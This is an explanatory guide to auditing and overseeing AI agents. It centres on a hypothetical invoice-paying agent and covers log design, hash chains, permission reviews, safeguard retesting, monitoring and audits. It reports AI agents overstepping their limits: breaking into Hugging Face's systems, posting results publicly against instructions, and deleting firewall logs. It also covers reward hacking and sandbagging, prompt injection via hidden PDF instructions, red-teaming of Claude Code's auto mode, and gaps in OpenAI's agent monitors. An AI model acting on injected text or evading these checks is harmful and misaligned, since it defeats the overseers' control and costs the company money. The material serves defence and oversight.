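| Record number and time | 18,204; 14 September 2026, 10:02:15 |
| Shared reference | INV-0914-017, which every system's log uses for this task |
| Person behind the task | Head of accounts, who approved the rule that starts a task for each invoice |
| Agent | Invoice agent, with the versions of its model, harness and payment tool |
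| Task | Process invoice 88213, under task token T-5531 |
| Material read | Hashes of the email, the PDF and order 4471 |
| Proposed action | Pay supplier 310 for invoice 88213: 1,840 euros |
| Checks | Supplier on the list, amount below 5,000 euros, day's total below 200,000 euros; version 7 of the rules |
| Human approval | Not needed |
| Action carried out | Same supplier, invoice and amount, in the live payment system |
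| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number |
| What changed | 1,840 euros left the company's account; order 4471 went from unpaid to paid |
| Hash of record 18,203 | A string of 64 characters |

The record needs to include the exact supplier, invoice and amount. AIMS, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent identity, sets out seven minimum audit fields. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these fields include the action but not details such as the recipient. A record with only these fields could show that an agent sent an email but not who it was sent to.

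The company should also record refused requests, so that an investigator can distinguish an attack that the software blocked from one that succeeded. It should record changes to permissions too, so that it can establish which permissions the agent had on the day in question.

Running the task again can't replace missing log entries, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's context and surroundings also vary between runs. The log therefore has to record the inputs and the action as they happen.

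The agencies want records that document how an agent reached its decisions, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy problems, and a developer's contract may prohibit logging it. Keeping a short explanation seems reasonable if the contract allows it, but an investigator should treat it as a lead to check, since a model can be wrong about why it acted.

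### Three places where records arise

The harness, the access gateway and the target system can each log the same payment. An access gateway is a checkpoint outside the agent that allows or refuses its requests, such as the token service that issues the invoice agent's payment credentials.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The invoice the model received, the payment it proposed, the tool's reply | Anything the harness didn't write down; use of the agent's credential from elsewhere |
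| Access gateway | Which identity asked for access, on whose behalf, and the decision | Why the model proposed the payment; whether it then went through |
| Target system (here, the payment system) | The payment itself, whichever program requested it | The email or instruction that led to it |

OpenAI also recommends logs from the machine the agent runs on, which help establish what state the agent was in when it acted.

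Zhao shows why one source is not enough with an invented case. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments in March and requires an approval in the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment. Four emails then turn out differently:

- For one email, the agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway all agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server holds a person's approval. This email met the policy.
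- For another, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, but the server holds no approval. If the server's log is complete, this single email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third, the server's log for that hour is missing. Nobody can tell whether an approval existed, and Zhao counts this as undecided, not as a violation.
- The mail gateway also delivered an email that the agent's log doesn't contain. The agent may have sent it, or a person may have used the same account.

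When a clerk approves an agent's request to make a 60,000-euro payment, the token service should record the approval, along with the supplier and the amount. If only the agent's chat window records the click, the evidence of approval comes from the software that needed it. Even the token service's record shows only that someone approved the payment from the clerk's account, and doesn't establish that the clerk understood it.

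An accurate log in the agent's own name can also hide an attack, as in the earlier hypothetical procurement case. The agencies add that detection software usually learns what normal behaviour looks like, and payments by a trusted agent fit that pattern.

Comparing logs helps with some attacks more than others. If a thief uses the invoice agent's stolen credential from another computer, the payment system logs a payment that is missing from the harness's log. If a hidden instruction in a PDF causes the payment, all three logs match. The only trace may be in the "material read" field, which an investigator can use to identify the PDF.

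### How a hash chain exposes changes

An attacker or an embarrassed employee may try to edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by storing with each entry a hash that depends on the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and H is the function that computes it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy function with three-digit hashes shows how the chain works. This function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment amount, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

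| Entry | Payment in euros | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,840 | 0 × 7 + 1,840 = 1,840 | 840 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 840 × 7 + 4,900 = 10,780 | 780 |
| 3 | 2,310 | 780 × 7 + 2,310 = 7,770 | 770 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment from 4,900 to 490 euros. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start. Entry 1 still gives 840. Entry 2 now gives 840 × 7 + 490 = 6,370, so its hash should be 370, but the log contains 780. The program reports a mismatch at entry 2.

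The forger could replace 780 with 370, but then entry 3 gives 370 × 7 + 2,310 = 4,900, so its hash should be 900, but the log contains 770. To hide one change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash as well.

The toy function is easy to defeat, since changing a payment by 1,000 euros leaves the last three digits the same. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash. A real chain also hashes the whole record, not only the amount.

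### What a hash chain misses

A forger who can rewrite the entire log can recalculate all the hashes, and the false chain, now ending in 900, will pass every check. The forger can also delete entry 3 without failing a check, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. To detect either change, the company needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, lets the operator fetch that hash and put it in storage that accepts additions but no changes. If the company does this every hour, it can detect changes to anything older than the last copy, but the forger could still remove entries added since then.

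Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the change to the last entry each time. It caught no forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. When the software also sealed the entries in batches and put a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, it caught every instance of tampering, with no false alarms. These results follow largely from the mathematics, so they show that the software works as designed, but not how it would fare against real attackers.

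The blockchain cost only about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network, but most companies probably don't need one. Bindschaedler and colleagues think it is justified when organisations in a dispute have no neutral party they all trust, but that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits.

The agent must not be able to change either the log or the copy. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it deletes them. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments that give them no write access to logs.

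A hash chain's most serious limit is that it can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's harness, then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

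Records can omit an agent's actions even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one.

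Careful reading is not enough to catch altered records. The best AI reader in the study flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while a panel of people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones.

A second record kept outside the harness worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the programs the agent started. They then compared this log with the harness's record to find events the record had omitted and entries that were suspect because the log didn't contain them. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or changed entries in the 84 unaltered records, but it found that SWE-agent's tool calls were missing from 15 of them.

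In an earlier test that used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless pattern. All the tests used coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so they provide little evidence about an agent that runs for months.

The invoice company already has a second record of its payments in the payment system and the bank statement. It can compare these with the harness's records to find payments the harness didn't record and recorded entries that have no matching payment. What the agent read is harder to check, because a system may not log which contracts the agent opened unless someone turns that logging on.

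### Recording hand-overs in long-running agents

Logs of tool calls can miss what happens between the calls. An agent that works for weeks keeps information in its current context, its session history and its long-term memory, and the harness moves it between them. In November, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposed recording eight kinds of hand-over. The middle column applies them to the invoice agent.

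| Hand-over | What could go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: the agent reads something | A PDF contains a hidden instruction | Source, trust level and hash of the text |
| Context assembly: the harness prepares the model's input | It loads an outdated rule file | Hashes of the rules, tool descriptions and recalled memories |
| Compaction: a model shortens a long session | The summary drops "do not pay disputed invoices" | Which rules and identifiers survived, and where the full text is |
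| Memory write: the agent saves a note | It saves a supplier's claim without checking it | Source, writer and result of any check |
| Consolidation: the agent merges notes | "The supplier says we agreed" becomes "we agreed" | The original notes, and how much authority each had |
| Action: the agent uses a tool | It uses one approval for two payments | Details of the action, the approval, and how often the agent has used it |
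| Rollback: the harness undoes some work | The model's server keeps traces of the cancelled work | Matching identifiers for the restored files, memory and server state |
| Delegation: the agent passes work on | The second agent receives too much access | The task, data and permissions passed on, and the result |

Shah and Kathrotia cite measurements suggesting that these failures are common in tests. In one benchmark, summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, merging notes lost the limits on how a source could be used in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Traces of cancelled work left on the server changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases.

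Hand-over records matter most when the cause and the harm are far apart. Suppose a supplier's email in May claims that the company agreed to pay the supplier's invoices without checking delivery. The agent saves the claim as a note, and a later merge with other notes drops the supplier's name. In August, the agent pays for goods that never arrived. A log of tool calls would show an ordinary payment, but an investigator with the hand-over records could trace the note back to the email.

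Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 constructed runs, half of them with a planted fault.

| Type of log | Faults detected | Normal runs flagged | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| A common tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All eight hand-overs | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last row probably overstates what a company would get, because the researchers chose the faults, built the records to expose the same kinds of fault, and didn't test the design in live use. The tests that removed fields are more useful. Without the links showing which text came from where, the share of faults traced to the correct step fell to 48.3%, the largest drop from any single removal. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording actions and approvals first, then adding those links, and leaving summaries and rollbacks for later.

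The Flight Recorder's designers tested it on questions an investigator might ask. To find which safety check had examined a destructive command, they searched the text of a plain log and got 79 matches, one of them correct. A search for who had delegated the command returned 13 matches, again with one correct. The Flight Recorder has separate fields for checks and delegations, and there both searches returned only the correct entry. The designers wrote the questions themselves and compared their recorder with a basic log, not a mature commercial product, but a company can get much of this benefit just by using named fields instead of free text.

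### When agents start other agents

Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, and the agencies warn that the people running the system may not see this happen. The agencies describe a group of agents that approves payments, in which one plans, another looks up information and a third acts. When a payment goes wrong, each agent's log covers only its own part, so nobody can tell which agent caused the error.

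Bindschaedler and colleagues link the agents' logs by including in each record of delegated work the identity of the agent that asked, the authority it passed on, and the hash of the request in that agent's own log. If the document reader returns the wrong order number, a clerk can trace the payment back through the invoice agent's request to the reader's answer and the PDF. If the two agents belong to different companies, the delegating company should also sign the request so that it can't later deny having made it, though this doesn't settle how the companies divide responsibility.

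Companies will mostly have to add these links themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found that none of the four frameworks and protocols they examined provides a complete, tamper-evident audit log by default. Their own broker logs the whole chain of delegation at every tool call.

### Log volume and privacy

The records take up little space unless the service is large. At the Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, the invoice agent's 6,000 tool calls would take up about three megabytes a month. For a large service, Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, each with a thousand hand-overs, would produce about half a terabyte daily.

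Most of the volume of an agent's logs comes from content such as prompts, documents and screenshots. For an agent that works by looking at a screen, the images from a thousand hand-overs can take up hundreds of megabytes or more. The agencies also say that much of what agents log is repetitive or irrelevant, which makes the useful entries harder to find.

Logging content also creates a privacy problem. Suppliers' emails contain names, phone numbers and bank details, and a complete log would copy them into a place where more people may read them, possibly for years. OpenAI advises keeping the references and decisions needed for a review while minimising the content. The invoice company could log a hash of each email and leave the email itself in the mailbox, but the hash is little use if someone deletes the email.

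An ordinary hash doesn't always hide the original value, because someone who knows the format of a bank account number can hash every possible number until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers, so that nobody can test guesses without the secret key, and keeping any full text that reviewers need in a restricted or encrypted store.

*aiAuthZ* lets a company erase content after its retention period from a log that nobody may otherwise change. It keeps the encrypted content outside the hash calculation. The hash chain covers a fingerprint of the content and the decision, so it still verifies after the content is erased. The log also records the erasure in a new entry.

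The Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can read only those three. The software derives these keys from a shared key for each batch, so deleting a single event's key erases nothing while the batch key survives. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the EU's data protection law, since that depends partly on whether the remaining data can still identify someone.

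Long-term memory makes deletion harder. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original text for as long as any memory derived from it exists, because otherwise nobody can trace the memory to its source. If the invoice agent remembers something from a supplier's email indefinitely, the company would have to keep the email indefinitely too. Setting an expiry date for the agent's memories would limit how long the company keeps both.

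### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

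These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

These rules apply to a system already in use before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent whose model and tools change every few months may soon lose the exemption, though whether a particular update counts as significant will depend on the facts.

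The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers. If the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants, the logging and retention duties would apply from the 2027 date. Other laws may require the company to keep payment records much longer than six months.

Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. It doesn't require hash chains either. Standards may supply some of the missing detail. In September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

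## Review records, permissions and safeguards

The invoice company now has a record of every payment, an inventory of what its agent can reach and a list of actions that need approval. These stay useful only if someone keeps checking them against the current agent, by regularly reading the records, comparing the permissions the agent holds with the ones it uses, and retesting the safeguards.

### What starts a review

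OpenAI advises companies to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. Companies should also reassess an agent when its model changes, since a developer can replace the model without changing anything else.

A company that rents its agent may never learn that the platform operator has switched models. Ordinary code can detect a switch by comparing the version numbers in each audit record with those in the previous one, and can open a review when a version changes. This check works only if the operator reports versions honestly, so the contract should also require notice of changes.

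The company also needs fixed review dates, because attackers learn new methods and other systems start to rely on the agent's output even when nobody changes the agent. The schedule below is an example with invented intervals.

| Job | Regular date | What brings it forward | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records | Every week | A new model, a supplier's complaint, a run of refused requests | A clerk who doesn't approve the agent's payments |
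| Compare permissions | Every quarter | A new tool or data source, a new owner, the end of a project | The IT department, with the head of accounts |
| Test the safeguards | Every six months | A new model or tool version, more autonomy, a higher limit, a newly published attack | The security team or outside testers |

### How much a sample can show

A clerk would need 167 hours to read all 2,000 monthly invoice records at five minutes each. The clerk therefore reads a sample of 100, which takes about eight hours.

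Suppose the agent handled a share p of the invoices badly, and the clerk picks records at random. Each record is fine with probability 1 − p. If the picks are independent, all n of them are fine with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad case is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 bad invoices among the 2,000, p is 1%, and a sample of 100 gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Records read | Chance of finding one of 20 bad invoices | Chance of finding one of 2 bad invoices |
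|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

The true chances are slightly higher, because the clerk never draws the same record twice. Even so, with only two bad invoices in the month, the clerk would have to read about 1,550 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Suppose the clerk reads 100 records and finds nothing wrong. The bad rate may still be above zero, and the same formula shows how high it could plausibly be. Setting the chance of a clean sample to 5% gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a clean sample of this size would turn up less than 5% of the time.

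The bound is 3% for 100 clean records, or 60 bad invoices a month. For 300 it is 1%, or 20 invoices. A clerk who reads 100 records a month for a year and finds nothing wrong lowers the bound to 0.25%, or five invoices a month, but only if the agent stayed the same all year. If the operator replaced the model at the start of November, the first ten months of records come from a different agent, and the 200 records since then support a bound of 1.5%, or 30 invoices a month.

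### Harm that a random sample misses

Both formulas hold only if the clerk recognises every bad payment in the sample. If the clerk spots only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 bad invoices in a sample of 100 drops from 63% to 39%, and the upper bound after a clean sample doubles to 6%. The security team can estimate the clerk's detection rate by planting a few forged records in the sample and counting how many the clerk reports.

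Reviewers will almost never catch some frauds, such as a false invoice sent from a supplier's hijacked account, because the record looks right in every field. Phoning a few of the suppliers in the sample might expose these frauds, but reviewing a bigger sample wouldn't.

Other harm is visible only across several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose steps could each look acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. A clerk who samples single tool calls will miss this. It is better to sample whole tasks, and occasionally everything the agent did with one supplier over a month.

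The clerk should also check payments where trouble is likely, such as those just under 5,000 euros or the first payment after a supplier's bank details change. Complaints and corrections can also point to problems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to find unknown failures from the way users respond. At the invoice company, a supplier might ask why the same invoice was paid twice, or a clerk might reverse a payment. These targeted checks don't count towards n in the formulas because they aren't random, so the company needs random checks too.

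A neglected review can be hard to tell from a good one, since both can find nothing wrong. Warning signs include a clerk getting through 100 records in ten minutes or missing forgeries planted as a test. A sample drawn only from the harness's log is inadequate because it leaves out payments made outside the harness with a stolen credential.

### AI models as readers

An AI model could read all 2,000 records. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. While falsely flagging 5% of clean transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding abilities).

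Suppose a model detected bad invoices as well as these models detected sandbagging, and two of the month's 2,000 invoices were bad. It would raise about 100 false alarms and catch an average of 1.6 bad invoices. A clerk could read the flagged records in about the same eight hours as a random sample of 100, which would contain an average of 0.1 bad invoices. Reading the flagged records would be a large improvement, but the test used programming and research tasks, and the rates may not carry over to invoices.

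Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they could test are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. If a share p of the records is bad, and the model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, the share it flags overall is f = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p), which gives p = (f − 0.05)/0.75. If it flags 140 of the 2,000 invoices, or 7%, the estimated bad rate is about 2.7%, or 53 invoices. But two bad invoices would raise the expected number of flags only from 100 to 101.5, and chance alone can easily move the count by ten.

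AI models have already been used to review agents' records in a serious investigation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated the incident and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and a message board of 1.2 million file fragments. METR warned that its AI analysts may have made errors it hadn't caught, and that one model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing.

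An invoice record is much shorter and easier to read, but if the AI reader is given the text of a supplier's PDF, an instruction hidden in it can still target the reader as well as the agent. The AI reader should therefore have no tools, and a person should still read some of the records it passes.

### Permissions held and permissions used

An access review compares the inventory, the system settings and the audit records. The inventory lists what the company believes the agent may do. The settings of the mailbox, database and payment system determine what it can do, and the audit records show what it has done. If a permission appears in the settings but not in the inventory, somebody granted it without recording it. If the audit records contain an action that the settings don't allow, the agent may have used another credential, and someone should investigate the same day.

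At the end of September, the invoice agent's review might look like this (the details are invented).

| Permission held | Use from July to September | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | 6,000 invoices | Keep |
| Read and edit orders | 6,000 lookups, no edits | Make the account read-only |
| Pay listed suppliers up to 5,000 euros each | 5,700 payments | Keep |
| Read the contracts folder | 12 times, all in July | Remove, and grant it per task if a clerk asks |
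| Email any address | 240 messages, all to listed suppliers from the template | Limit to listed suppliers and the template |

A report of "unused permissions" would have missed most of this excess access, because the agent used the order database and the email tool regularly but had more access to each than it needed. The company also can't tell from usage whether the agent needs a permission. An agent may open a folder every day without needing it, or need one only for the annual audit. The head of accounts therefore has to name the task that each permission serves. If nobody can, the company can suspend the permission for a few weeks and see whether anything stops working.

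OpenAI also recommends reviewing capabilities in combination. The agent's five permissions make ten pairs, which a reviewer can go through in an afternoon. The reviewer would notice the pair that combines access to contracts with outgoing email. With n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an agent with 40 permissions has 780. Nobody will consider them all, which is another reason to keep the list of permissions short.

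After a company removes a permission from an agent, someone should try to use that permission with the agent's credential. If the credential still opens a contract the next morning, the company has updated its list of permissions without changing the agent's access.

In a careless access review, a manager receives a spreadsheet of 300 permissions and approves them all, much as programmers click through permission prompts. If a year of reviews has removed none of an agent's permissions even though its work has changed, the reviewer probably isn't reading the list.

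### Testing the safeguards again

The security team can test the invoice agent's safeguards by trying things that should fail. In a copy of the system with the same settings, it might:

- send an invoice for 5,001 euros, and another from an unlisted supplier;
- submit payments until they pass the daily cap of 200,000 euros;
- revoke a task token and then try to pay with it;
- send a PDF with a hidden instruction to email a contract;
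- edit an old audit record and see whether anyone notices.

OpenAI recommends showing that a control works at the boundary it protects. For the first test, that means sending the request directly to the payment system as well as through the harness, because someone who stole the credential could bypass the harness.

The team also has to confirm that each safeguard is running in the live system. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor OpenAI has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time. The team can catch this kind of neglect by running a harmless test action each week that should trigger an alarm.

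Testing a limit set in ordinary code usually gives a clear pass or fail. A safeguard built on a model will block some attacks and miss others, so testers have to measure how often it blocks them. They also need new attacks, because a developer who has seen the test set can fix those exact cases and leave the safeguard open to similar ones.

### The Apollo Research cycle

Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer. Anthropic describes the work as a cycle of finding, fixing and verifying.

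1. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The attacks covered data theft, threats related to safety and a broad range of other failures.
2. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded, with recommendations.
3. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. For example, the reviewer can now tell whether code is going to a public or a private repository, which can make the same command a leak or a routine step.
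4. Apollo tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

On the retest, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Out of 1,000 hypothetical attacks, the old version would have missed 120 and caught 880. The new version would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the 880, for a total of about 78 misses, or 7.8%. This is close to the reported 7%, given that the published figures are rounded. Apollo would not have noticed the 18 new misses if it had retested only the attacks that the old version missed. A retest therefore has to include attacks that the safeguard caught last time.

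The held-out set is the best part of the design, because improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the fix was general. The set is useful only until the developer sees it, so each new cycle needs a new one. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks there were. It also doesn't report how many harmless actions the stronger version blocked, which matters because a reviewer can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions. Anthropic warns that the attacks were built to find failures, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

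### Ten attempts at 7%

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 7% chance of getting past the reviewer and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. At the old miss rate of 12%, it would have been 72%.

The 52% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and the real chance could be lower or higher. If the reviewer always gives the same answer to the same attack, repeating it ten times still has only a 7% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 52%. Auto mode hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the first three gets through is about 20%. If all three are blocked, the outcome depends on how carefully the user reads each request.

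Independence also matters when no attack succeeds. The Trajectory Labs test described earlier recorded no successes in 720 attacks on the Claude models in auto mode, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But if the ten runs of each of the 72 scenarios nearly always end the same way, the test amounts to 72 independent attempts, and the bound is about 4%.

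### Tests built from past failures

Real failures can suggest tests that nobody thought of beforehand. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. In one case, it was told to post some results only to the company's Slack, but it also published them on a public site.

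OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. It then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access after this test.

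A replay that ends without harm doesn't prove that a safeguard works. OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action the second time, and that the recreated environment isn't exact, so the safeguard may have had nothing to block. The invoice company can address this by testing the limits directly, without the model, and by running each replay many times. It should keep every past incident as a permanent test and add tests for new attacks.

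### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

AI developers run agents inside their own companies, often with models they haven't released, and they face the same three jobs on a larger scale. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system with four automated layers followed by a human response:

- **Activation probes** look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally while it works.
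- **A model-based reviewer** is a second AI model that assesses the agent's activity.
- **An investigative agent** can look into a case further.
- **Automated investigation** is the last layer before human responders.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat, and describes probes that detect it in real time. A probe uses little enough computing to run continuously, whereas an investigation by an agent uses far more. This is presumably why the probes run first and the agent investigates second, so that only a small share of the activity reaches a person.

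OpenAI checks the monitors by running them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat them. These checks correspond roughly to the invoice company's replays, record reviews and attack tests. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

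If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off the monitor, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. A monitor that was not used in training gives better evidence of whether the behaviour has stopped, for the same reason that Apollo's held-out attacks were better evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and explains the limits of each.

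*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outside testers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found gaps in the coverage of an earlier version of the monitoring system. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that OpenAI has since told METR it fixed all the vulnerabilities that affect its production safeguards, but that METR hasn't evaluated this claim.

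The testers had unusually good access for three weeks. They could see OpenAI's code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. But they examined the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it. The findings METR published on 22 October therefore described a version that was three months old.

### Audits and certificates

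The invoice company can't inspect the developer's monitors or the platform operator's servers, so it has to rely on others for evidence about them. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence a provider can supply, and to ask outside vendors for their threat models and past security audits. This evidence comes in several forms that certify different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Auditors read an organisation's policies and risk assessments, interview staff and check that it follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate shows that someone is responsible for reviewing agents and has a process for doing so, but not that a particular agent resists prompt injection.

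AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that since July, certified providers have been able to display a mark in a public registry that buyers already use to compare the security of cloud services. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that in October the American accountants' body AICPA joined with the company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of report in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls.

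One certified platform is similar to the invoice example. BlackLine, which sells agents for companies' financial operations, said in November that it was the first platform of its kind to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A company renting an agent from a certified provider should ask which version the assessors tested, and when. It would still need to review its own settings, such as the supplier list and the payment limits.

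*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check the safety and security claims of companies developing the most capable models. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The first level matches the best current practice. The near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, which gives auditors more access and covers risks across the whole company. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

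| Check | Access | What it supports | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own review | All its own settings and records, little of its suppliers' systems | Its decisions about its own agent | At the next relevant change, though staff can repeat it at once |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, procedures, staff interviews | The organisation has a working process for managing AI | Reviewed yearly, while an agent may change every month |
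| AIUC-1 certificate | The provider's agent, under third-party assessment | The agent met the standard when assessed | When the model, tools or safeguards change |
| Proposed frontier AI audit | Non-public information, such as model internals, training processes and governance records, depending on the level | The developer's safety and security claims | In some respects, within days or weeks |

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to continuous automated checks. The invoice company could do the same with its own test reports. A report might be valid only for one model version, one set of tools and a 5,000-euro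 limit, and expire after six months even if none of these changed.

The quality of an audit also depends on the auditor, whom the audited company usually pays. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry, and they propose a body to oversee auditors. Their contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1, all of which could gain from more demand for assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors in connection with the White House's AI accord. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments too. A buyer can at least ask who paid for an audit, who chose the tests and whether the auditor was free to publish a bad result.

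## Respond when an agent causes harm

Even with regular reviews, the invoice company should expect to pay a forged invoice one day. It then responds in four steps. It first stops the agent, then contains the damage by revoking access, holding queued payments and saving the records. Next, it recovers by repairing what it can. Finally, it learns from the failure by changing the system to make a repeat less likely.

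The company should decide before launch who may stop the agent, and let that person stop it without asking for approval. Pausing the agent needlessly makes some payments a day late, but an hour spent looking for the right manager could cost far more.

### Why stopping is separate from revoking

A stop button stops the harness from calling the model or running tools, but the agent's credentials stay valid, so a thief who has copied one can keep using it. If the company revokes only the payment credential, the agent keeps running and can still send email with another credential. A revoked token may also work for a few more minutes. Neither stopping the agent nor revoking its credentials cancels a job it has already handed to another system.

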